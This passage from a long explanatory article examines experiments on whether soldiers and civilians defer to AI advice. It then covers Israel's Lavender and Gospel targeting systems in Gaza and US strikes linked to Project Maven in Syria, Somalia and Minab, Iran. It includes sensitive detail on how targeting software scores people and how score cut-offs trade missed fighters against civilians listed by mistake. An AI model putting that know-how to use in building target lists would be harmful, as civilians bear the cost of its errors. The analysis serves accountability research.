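An officer's view of the enemy may affect whether they approve a strike as much as the source of the advice does. A commenter on Schneier on Security who had read the paper's tables noted that approval rates rose with vengefulness towards the adversary, and that men and conservatives approved more strikes. A commander worried about careless approvals could therefore miss other factors by asking only how much the staff trust the software.

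Senior American officers' trust in AI also seems to depend on the circumstances. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, the casualties that followed and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

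Average trust rose from 0.59 for AI with moderate precision to 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for strikes. They also trusted it more when people kept some control and when international rules governed it. Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

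The survey shows that officers can name sensible conditions for trusting AI, but it measured only attitudes, and the officers never had to accept or reject advice from an AI. An officer who reports moderate trust may still approve every recommendation on a busy night. The descriptions also stated how precise the AI was, which real users usually have to judge for themselves.

### Seeing for yourself

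The Australian experiment did measure behaviour. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), trainee officers played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 short films in which a stranger approached the team, and either clicked the mouse to shoot or let the film run. In one set of films the stranger produced a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. Some films had correct labels like those object-recognition software produces, some had wrong ones, and the rest had no labels. The right decision was to shoot only if the stranger had a weapon.

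The first 54 participants watched clear footage. They decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong ones. These differences were not statistically significant. The researchers suspected that the films were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred them and tested another 27 trainees. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% overall to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

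*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) offers two explanations. The researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong, so participants may have ignored them all. People also tend to trust their own eyes over second-hand information, particularly when it comes from an unfamiliar tool.

But participants sometimes misjudged what they saw. In the clear footage, the researchers' model put the chance of a correct decision at 94% when the stranger carried a rifle and 32% when the stranger carried the camera, which had an unusual shape, so most participants shot a person who was holding a camera. A correct label could have helped most in those films. However, the model estimated only one average effect of labels for each set of films, so it cannot show whether they helped with the camera in particular.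 If they did not, participants shot simulated bystanders because they ignored the software.

With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed an effect. In the blurred films, the model's estimated rate of correct decisions about a person with a rifle was 87% with a wrong label and roughly 70% with no label. The difference was not statistically significant and is probably noise, since a wrong label should not help. But if chance can produce a gap that large, the experiment could have missed a real effect of the same size.

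Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied people who could not check an AI's advice for themselves. The participants, none recruited from the military, carried out a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, disagreed with participants in a randomly chosen half of the rounds.

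The first experiment tested 135 students and the second tested 423 adults online. When the robot disagreed with them, the students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and the online participants 67.3%. Accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1% to 53.8% among the students and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The loss across all rounds was about half as large, roughly 9 and 12 percentage points, because the robot disagreed only half the time and people almost always kept their answer when it agreed.

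The robot's appearance had little effect. Students deferred as much to a projection as to a life-sized machine in the room. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when the disagreement appeared in a text box beside a plain device. Confidence in their own memory mattered more. Students who kept their answers had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, and those who changed them at 49.

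Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong propensity to over-trust. They suggest participants could have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed so often. But that inference is difficult for someone unsure of their own answers, because even a perfect adviser would disagree in 45% of rounds with a person who is right 55% of the time.

Whether to give way depends on who is more likely to be right. If a is the person's accuracy, r is the robot's, and their errors are independent, the chance that the robot is right when the two disagree is

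r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)]

This is above one half exactly when r is greater than a. The online participants were right 65% of the time on their own. A participant who believed the robot was right 80% of the time would give it a 68% chance of being right when they disagreed, so deferring to it would be sensible. The robot was guessing, so the true chance was 35%. Participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.9. Their mistake was to believe the robot was better without evidence, and the experiment gave them no feedback that could have corrected this belief.

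### Why the results differ

The percentages are not directly comparable because Holbrook and colleagues report how often people gave way when the robot disagreed, while Kahn and colleagues' adjusted rates cover all the rounds with wrong advice, including those in which the participant had already made the same mistake. If participants were right at first as often as they were during practice, cadets gave up a correct answer for a wrong one about 11% of the time and civilians about 35%. This rough estimate suggests that the civilians' behavior in the aircraft test was closer to that of Holbrook and colleagues' volunteers than it appears from the published figures.

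| Experiment | Participants | What they could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Aircraft features, some hidden | Changed 23% of answers after advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Aircraft features, visible in the rounds analysed | Followed 8.3% of wrong AI advice (adjusted) |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Details behind the proposal, in one version | Less willing to approve strikes proposed by AI |
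| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | The film itself, clear or blurred | No significant effect of labels |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 students and online adults | Nothing beyond memory | Gave way in 58% and 67% of disagreements |

The chance to check the AI's advice probably explains much of the remaining difference. Cadets could compare the wings and tail with a guide, and the Australians could watch the stranger's hands. Holbrook and colleagues' volunteers could no longer see the symbol they needed when they looked at the final picture. They could look at that picture for as long as they liked, so time pressure cannot explain why they deferred so much. In the aircraft test, people changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but the researchers made those rounds harder by both hiding more features and allowing less time, so the effect of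 time alone is unknown.

Warnings that the AI could be wrong do not explain the difference in results either. The Australians were warned and ignored the labels, while Holbrook and colleagues' volunteers followed the robot even though the robot itself warned them. A warning seems to do little good unless people have some other basis for a decision.

High stakes also had different effects. The Israeli personnel grew warier of AI as expected civilian harm rose, and they could act on their doubts by refusing the strike. Holbrook and colleagues removed that option by telling participants that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. With no safe choice, doubt gave participants no reason to prefer one answer over the other. Even so, the robot had more trouble persuading them to change "civilian" to "enemy", and so to kill, than the reverse.

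Many proposals for safer AI would have people decide before they see the advice. The aircraft test and the drone simulation both did this, and their results still differed widely, so answering first does not prevent people from deferring to the AI when they have little confidence in their own answer. It may still help, but none of these researchers compared people who answered first with people who saw the advice first, as an officer usually does when reviewing a target that software has nominated.

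Military training is the remaining possible explanation for the difference in results. Every experiment with soldiers found little deference to AI, while both experiments with civilians found more. But it was also the soldiers who were given tasks they could check or strikes they could refuse, which could also explain the difference. Only Kahn and colleagues gave soldiers and civilians the same task, and their two groups differed in other ways besides training.

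### From a test to a targeting cell

These results lead to very different forecasts for the same workload. The cell in the previous section gets 1,000 recommendations a day, of which 50 are wrong. If its reviewers accepted wrong advice as often as the cadets did, about four errors a day would get through. About nine would get through at the civilians' rate, and about 29 at the rate of Holbrook and colleagues' students.

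The best forecast depends on the kind of error. If software has labelled a lorry as a missile launcher in a sharp image, the reviewer is in a similar position to a cadet looking at an aircraft. The barracks that has become a clinic is closer to the drone simulation because the image may not reveal the error, although a real analyst can sometimes telephone someone to check. A cell may therefore be good at catching mislabelled vehicles but poor at catching outdated information about buildings, and a test that used only vehicles would overestimate its overall ability to catch errors.

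All the experiments were also too short to show how people change with experience. Cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, and no participant in the aircraft, Australian or drone tests made more than 12 decisions on the main task. The advisers in the aircraft and drone tests were wrong about half the time, and people would soon stop using a targeting system with that error rate. The soldiers in these tests never had the long run of correct advice that can lead people to check less.

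Participants also answered as individuals, with no quota to meet. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that standing procedures could make personnel rely on AI more than its accuracy warrants, even if no individual is biased. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

Real operations could also make people more careful. A survey taken for a fraction of a percent of a course grade is easy to rush, and a wrong answer does not get anyone killed. But people who know researchers are studying their judgement may take more care than they would on an ordinary shift. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

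Some of the military participants were not people who do this work. The cadets were about 22 years old, and only four of the 81 Australian trainees had combat experience. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their test with non-commissioned officers, other services, and mid- and late-career officers. More experienced personnel might be better at spotting errors, or more used to approving what the system gives them.

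A more realistic trial would have working analysts use software that is nearly always right for full shifts. The researchers would plant some errors that are visible in the image and others that only a separate source could reveal. They would also leave some genuine targets off the list to test for errors of omission. Half the teams would have a daily quota. The researchers would count the good targets that teams rejected as well as the bad ones they approved.

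Such a trial would take a long time because realistic errors are rare. If a team reviews 300 recommendations in a shift and 1% are wrong, it encounters three errors. Observing 100 errors under each condition would take about 33 shifts with a quota and another 33 without. In an aircraft test where the advice is wrong half the time, 20 people doing ten rounds each would encounter 100 errors, which is probably why researchers design their experiments that way.

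## What is known about Israel's AI-generated target lists in Gaza?

Israel's war in Gaza began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people and abducted 240 on 7 October 2023. According to Israeli intelligence officers who took part in the campaign, analysts had thousands of names to get through and superiors who shouted for more targets, pressure that participants in the short experiments did not face. The officers spoke anonymously, and the military disputes much of their account. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, notes that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

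### How a score becomes a target list

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, gave the first public account of the AI system of that name. Six intelligence officers told Abraham that the system gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

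Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their study of Lavender, identify its scoring method as positive-unlabeled learning. The developers start with a small set of people the military knows to be militants and a far larger set whose status is unknown. The software finds what the known militants have in common, then measures how closely everyone else resembles them. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phone or address can raise a person's score. But a police officer or a militant's brother may have similar contacts, and Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked such people by mistake. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training examples included civil defence workers, which would make the software more likely to pick out civilians.

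Gospel proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, describes it as software built on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepts, satellite images and social media. One algorithm looks for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said analysts could produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the software arrived, and that it then generated 100 a day. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list and alerted officers when any of them reached their family home.

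Someone has to choose a cut-off, the score above which a person goes on the target list. Lowering it misses fewer fighters but wrongly lists more civilians. The table below is for an imaginary population of a million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. All its numbers are invented.

| Cut-off | Fighters listed | Fighters missed | Civilians listed | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
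| 90 | 12,000 | 18,000 | 600 | 5% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2,200 | 10% |
| 70 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 24% |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70 halves the number of missed fighters but nearly quadruples the number of listed civilians. Of the 10,800 names this adds, 5,800, or 54%, belong to civilians, a much higher share than in the list as a whole. Yet even at 70, the software correctly leaves out more than 99% of civilians, a figure its developers could truthfully advertise. Better software would improve the results at every cut-off, but someone would still have to choose which cut-off to use.

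The Israeli military set the score threshold for targets. A colonel who ran the data science centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said in a 2023 lecture, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the threshold changed with the demand for targets. On days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and at times the looser definition included police and civil defence staff. B. did not say who ordered each change. Relatively low-ranking personnel made some related decisions. Another source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system without consulting anyone, after noticing that the number of attacks had fallen.

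### Twenty seconds and 10%

At its peak, according to Abraham's sources, Lavender marked 37,000 people, most of them suspected junior militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that Lavender had identified 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. For junior targets, they only had to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. B. spent about 20 seconds on each check and did dozens a day.

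That check could not protect a man whom Lavender had listed by mistake. B. said most of the system's mistakes happened when a militant gave a phone to a son, a brother or some other man, who then became the target.

If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. Both figures are disputed, and the estimate is rough for other reasons too. A sample of 300 with 10% errors is compatible with a true rate between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The list also reached 37,000 only when the definition of a militant was broad, so if the sample came from a shorter list, the added names probably had a higher error rate. Abraham describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, which runs a government as well as an armed wing. If the checkers counted Hamas civil servants as correct results, the list contained more civilians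 than the 10% error rate implies.

Other considerations point the other way. The check on sex would have removed women from the total, and a place on the list did not always lead to a strike. Officers gave inconsistent accounts of how many strikes followed. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, but others said the army first approved wholesale use of the list at about that time. Another said that a few weeks later the tracking programs covered everyone on the list.

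### The military's reply and a second investigation

In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. The denial is hard to reconcile with the colonel's lecture, which described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The claim about directives is easier to reconcile with the officers' testimony, because a unit can skip a check that its orders require.

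*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) reports that Israel has also compared the system to a glorified Excel sheet. A spreadsheet can rank people by score and apply a cut-off, so the comparison does little to rule out that the system does this.

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and reported that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. Two of them said that the military originally required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person confirmed that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male.

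Kahn and colleagues, citing only this article, conclude that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect" and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. The conclusion about confidence levels fits B.'s account of a cut-off that moved with demand, but the one about review times goes further than the article does. A range that begins at three minutes suggests that not every review took 20 seconds, but confirming that someone is male need not take longer than B. said. Practice probably varied with the unit, the week and the seniority of the target.

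The same investigation gives some reason to doubt that a staff shortage forced the short reviews. About 300 soldiers worked in the target centre around the clock. If all of them had spent eight hours a day on Lavender's names, they could have reviewed 37,000 people for 20 minutes each in about five days. They also had buildings to process, and not all of them were reviewers, so the reviews would have taken longer. One of Abraham's sources instead defended the short checks by saying that a junior militant did not justify the manpower and time.

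### What emerged in 2025 and 2026

An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using AI from Microsoft and OpenAI at nearly 200 times the level before the October 2023 attack. This figure measures usage and doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed targets.

More testimony came in September 2026 with the documentary *'NAZA'*, named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) describe interviewing 24 soldiers for the film, most of them intelligence officers. According to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*, officers described an AI-assisted system that drew on thousands of hacked phones, and said the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone could be enough to trigger a strike. One officer told the film-makers of hundreds of cases in which they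 knew a family was in the house and approved the bombing anyway. More careful checks of the target's identity would not have saved those families.

Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reports that the military denied letting AI select targets, ignoring the results of strikes or approving attacks that risked 500 civilian deaths. The military also said the witnesses were not fully qualified to testify, according to Shapiro (2026), in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*. Zlochin's (2026) opinion article, *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, raises the same doubt and argues that the film misrepresents a system meant to minimise casualties. The doubt about the witnesses has some force where they describe policy, because an analyst may never learn why commanders chose a particular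 limit on civilian deaths. It has less force where analysts describe their own work, such as how long they spent on a name.

The film's 24 soldiers are also weaker corroboration of the 2024 report than they appear, because they may include some of the report's six sources. Yuval Abraham worked on both, and +972 had already published some of the film's testimony. The Washington Post's reporting came from another newsroom, but its sources are mostly anonymous too, so outsiders can't rule out that some of them are the same people.

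| Claim | Who could know | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people marked | Staff who ran Lavender | Dated copies of the list, with the cut-off then in force |
| Reviews of about 20 seconds | The reviewers and their supervisors | Time stamps for opening and approving each name |
| Errors in about 10% of cases | Staff who checked the sample | The sample itself, the definition of an error and a fresh check by outsiders |
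| Cut-off lowered when targets ran short | Officers who changed it or used the longer lists | A log of the settings, set beside each day's orders |
| Human-derived intelligence cut from two pieces to one | Analysts and the commanders who changed the rule | Both versions of the written procedure |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Commanders, military lawyers and target-room officers | Written orders and a sample of strike approvals |

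The military would hold any such records. Bodies recovered from a house can show who died there, but not the score that led to its being put on a target list.

### Deference, accepted error or looser rules

If the officers' testimony is broadly accurate, reviewers may have deferred to the software, commanders may have knowingly accepted its error rate, or the rules may have allowed more civilian deaths than before. All three could have happened together, but each makes different people responsible.

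If reviewers had the time and authority to investigate a doubtful name and approved it because the software had picked it, they would be responsible, along with whoever trained and supervised them. B. did trust Lavender, saying "It has proven itself" and calling it more reliable than a soldier who had just lost a friend. Grieving analysts working at the same pace might have made more mistakes, though nobody has published an error rate for them. But Abraham's sources also said that the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order, so their trust in it may have mattered little. The experiments with Israeli personnel found no automation bias, which fits this reading, though the participants were not under such orders.

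According to The Washington Post, intelligence reports did not tell senior commanders whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. That would have made it hard for them to adjust how much they trusted the software.

If commanders saw the 90% result, judged it good enough and removed the individual checks, responsibility shifts to them and to any lawyers who cleared the decision, because a reviewer who spent 20 seconds on a name was following policy. The organisation could still have over-relied on the system. A proper check would almost certainly have been worth the delay, since one name in ten was wrong, a family was in the house and the target would probably come home again the next night. Woodcock and Rehak go further and argue that using Lavender this way systematically violates international humanitarian law.

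The rules on civilian harm could matter more than either. Two of Abraham's sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and had previously allowed none for targets of that rank. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, which collects soldiers' testimony, put the number at about 15. The military says it weighs each strike individually and does not set such limits by category.

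An invented example shows how much these limits could matter. If 10% of the targets in 1,000 strikes on homes were civilians listed by mistake, and each strike killed an average of five other civilians, 5,100 civilians would die. Perfect identification would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes and save 600 people, leaving 4,500 dead. If the software's error rate stayed the same but the military waited until targets were away from their families, so that each strike killed an average of one other civilian, 1,100 would die.

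Applying the limits also depended on estimates that could be wrong. The Washington Post describes a program that estimated building occupancy from the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast, and showed green when occupancy was 25% or less. In a district of 1,000 residents, 200 connected phones would give 20% and a green light. If each phone's owner had one child without a phone, the true figure would be 40%. Human Rights Watch (2024) found faulty data and inexact approximations in four digital tools Israel used in Gaza.

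On this explanation, responsibility extends to the commanders and lawyers who set the limits, and possibly to the politicians who pressed them. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting held about 48 hours into the war. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, he asked "Why not 5,000 targets?" When he heard that the army had not approved that many, he replied "I don't care about targets". Ben Daniel argues that AI made killing on this scale possible and made each strike look like a lawful decision. The exchange also suggests that the pressure to bomb did not depend on having a list.

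The available testimony better supports the view that the military accepted errors and loosened its rules than the view that reviewers simply deferred to the software, because the officers mostly describe instructions and quotas. Records of rejected names would be a good way to test this. Deference would be more plausible if reviewers were free to reject names and rarely did. But if superiors overruled them or demanded replacements, the reviewers' trust in the software would have made little difference.

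## What part has AI played in American strikes that killed civilians?

Nobody outside the military knows whether AI was involved in most American strikes, whereas Israeli officers have described how they used Lavender. Even where AI was involved, the same people might have ordered the same strike without it. AI can also contribute to a death without making a mistake, for example by finding a vehicle that a commander then wrongly takes for a threat.

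There is fairly good evidence that AI played a part in a helicopter attack in Syria in 2019, and weak evidence that it played a part in a rise in civilian deaths in Somalia after 2017. Evidence from the 2026 missile strike on an Iranian school suggests that AI made an old human error more likely to kill people.

### A van in Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Three farm labourers were driving home through the village from an olive press when US aircraft fired on their van. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. Barakat Ahmad Barakat survived but lost his right arm.

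The part that AI played became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and developed software to find people and vehicles in drone video. The Maven Smart System later grew out of it. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), most US surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

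According to a confidential 2020 Pentagon report described in NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), troops saw the van at 11:26 p.m. near an intersection where US forces had just fought combatants. The van turned towards the compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead. It drove another 165 metres before anyone tried to stop it. An aircraft then fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of the van and hit it as it kept moving. At 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react.

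The military called the allegations that the men were civilians "not credible" and said they were enemy combatants who had ignored warnings. But it had found no weapons, as NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) noted, and it withdrew an early claim that someone in the van had fired on the helicopters. The pilot had reported secondary explosions, which would suggest that the van carried explosives, but the report could not establish what they were. Investigators apparently did not contact Barakat. US Central Command later opened a second review, which it described as "nearing the end" in NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024), but it never released the results.

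If Manson's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and people then judged the vehicle hostile. That makes AI part of the chain of events that killed the two men, but it does not show that anyone relied on it too much. A commander told that the system has found a vehicle might assume the vehicle is suspicious, though the software marks ordinary vehicles too. Nobody has published what the commander was told.

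The soldiers might also have noticed the van without AI. At 15 miles an hour, it would have covered the remaining 180 metres to their position in about 27 seconds. They might then have fired on it at closer range, or recognised it as a farm van. Early detection should have given them more time to warn the driver, but US forces fired no warning shots at the van until the end of its 165-metre drive, which took about 25 seconds at that speed.

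### Somalia before and after Maven

Judging whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common requires data from more than one strike, so Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase used by US special forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives Airwars's counts for the two years on either side of that date. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from those counts.

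| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths per strike rose by about a third, while the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for the other 19. Software that finds more targets could cause such an increase in strikes, and so more deaths, without making each strike less accurate.

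Chance alone could explain the higher rate, because the shares in the table correspond to only about 9 harmful strikes before Maven and a little over 30 after.

The larger difficulty is that the US loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia shortly before Maven arrived. In early 2017 President Donald Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the target had to pose a threat to the United States. Under the new rules, the military could attack anyone it deemed a member of the militant group al-Shabaab, with less vetting by other agencies, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes.

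Even without AI, these changes would probably have increased the number of strikes and the risk in each one. Suppose a commander is 90% sure that a house holds no civilians. A rule requiring near certainty would probably forbid the attack, while a looser rule might allow it, whether the intelligence came from software or from a person watching a screen.

The comparison is also harder because the rules changed several months before Maven arrived, so the "before" figures already include some strikes under the looser rules. Comparing only those months with the period after December 2017 would keep the rules closer to constant but leave few strikes to count.

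Some of the later strikes may not have involved Maven either. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some use out of it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong, and operators who saw that many errors were unlikely to become complacent.

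They had less reason to be careful about Somalia itself. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. US Africa Command also recognised very few mistakes, maintaining that hundreds of airstrikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties (The Intercept, 2020). Both came from an April 2018 strike that the command first said had killed five "terrorists" (The Intercept, 2019). If it recorded other dead civilians as militants, analysts would have learned little about when their targeting was wrong, with or without AI.

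Shabibi is right that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but the same figures do not show that it increased harm either. AI may have added to the deaths, made no difference, or prevented some of the deaths that looser rules would otherwise have caused. Finding out which happened would require a list of the strikes that used Maven. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), that list is classified for Iraq and Syria, where the software also arrived in December 2017.

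The military may not always have such a list. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped to identify them. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The US accepted that it had killed a civilian. When reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" it had been used, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the AI-assisted strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Even if AI did pick out the car, it may have done so correctly, and al-Rawi may have died because he went unnoticed.

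### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Families were on their way to collect their children because the war had begun.

Published death tolls for the Minab strike range from 157 to 182. The lowest, 157, comes from a UN fact-finding mission and is reported in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* gives the figure from Iran's ambassador to the UN, and Egypt Independent gives the one from Iranian state media.

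| Deaths | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|
| 157, including 123 boys and girls | UN fact-finding mission |
| At least 168 | Information cited in a separate UN communication in July |
| At least 175 | Iran's ambassador to the UN |
| 182: 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media |

The mission's count implies that 34 adults died, compared with 14 in the state media's, so the two disagree about who the victims were as well as how many died. The number 168 is the total in one count and the number of children in another, so someone may have confused the two. If 168 is the total, it is only 11 higher than the mission's figure. The mission's count is the best available because it comes from an investigation by a body that was not fighting in the war.

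The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, "making a civilian object the object of an attack". That finding does not depend on whether AI was to blame. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument would apply equally to an attack planned without AI.

### How the school stayed on the target list

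The building once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It was walled off from the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis by Amnesty International cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A Guard naval site remained less than 100 yards away.

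In September 2026, Bloomberg reported what officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review had found about an American strike on an Iranian school. The fullest account of Bloomberg's report is *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter. Its headline overstates AI's role, which the officials described as one cause among several. They also cited old intelligence and imagery, and staff cuts that left no civilian-protection specialist to review the site.

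The intelligence had been wrong for years. By 2017 the school had its own entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch, playground markings and brightly painted walls. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, which continued to list the site as military.

Central Command used target coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. Maven then included the site in its recommendations for the first day. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much, and that some expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Maven gave no such warning for Minab. If reviewers took that to mean the record was sound, they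 made an error of omission.

Another account puts more of the blame on people who ignored warnings in the software, which would be the opposite of relying on it too much. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials disregarded them for "expediency".

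Both accounts could be true. The warnings may have appeared in a different program from Maven, or different people may have seen them. A general notice that a record is old is also easier to dismiss than a message that a specific building now has a playground. Adding more warnings would do little to prevent such strikes if commanders allow staff to skip them.

Maven's maker, Palantir, told Bloomberg that it is "not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven did not create the false record, so this defence has some merit. But Palantir later added a function to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed, which suggests the software could have done more.

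### A thousand targets in a day

The war's opening attack struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is one every 86 seconds. According to the opening of Katrina Manson's NPR interview, in a transcript archived by Stealth Edit Watch, this was nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003. O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 targets after one month, which would average about 430 a day. If that total were instead spread over the Pentagon's figure of 38 days, the average would be about 340.

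Maven proposed courses of action for US strike units, including weapons and routes of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

The school in Minab was probably a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance. Human reviewers normally check such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which draws on interviews with former military leaders. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each would take 333 hours, which 21 people could complete in two eight-hour days.

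Those reviewers would, however, have needed to look beyond the main database, because rereading the old record would not have helped. Public information about the school was easy to find, and Albergotti notes that the school even appeared in Iranian business listings. Twenty minutes spent on an internet search and a recent satellite image might have saved it.

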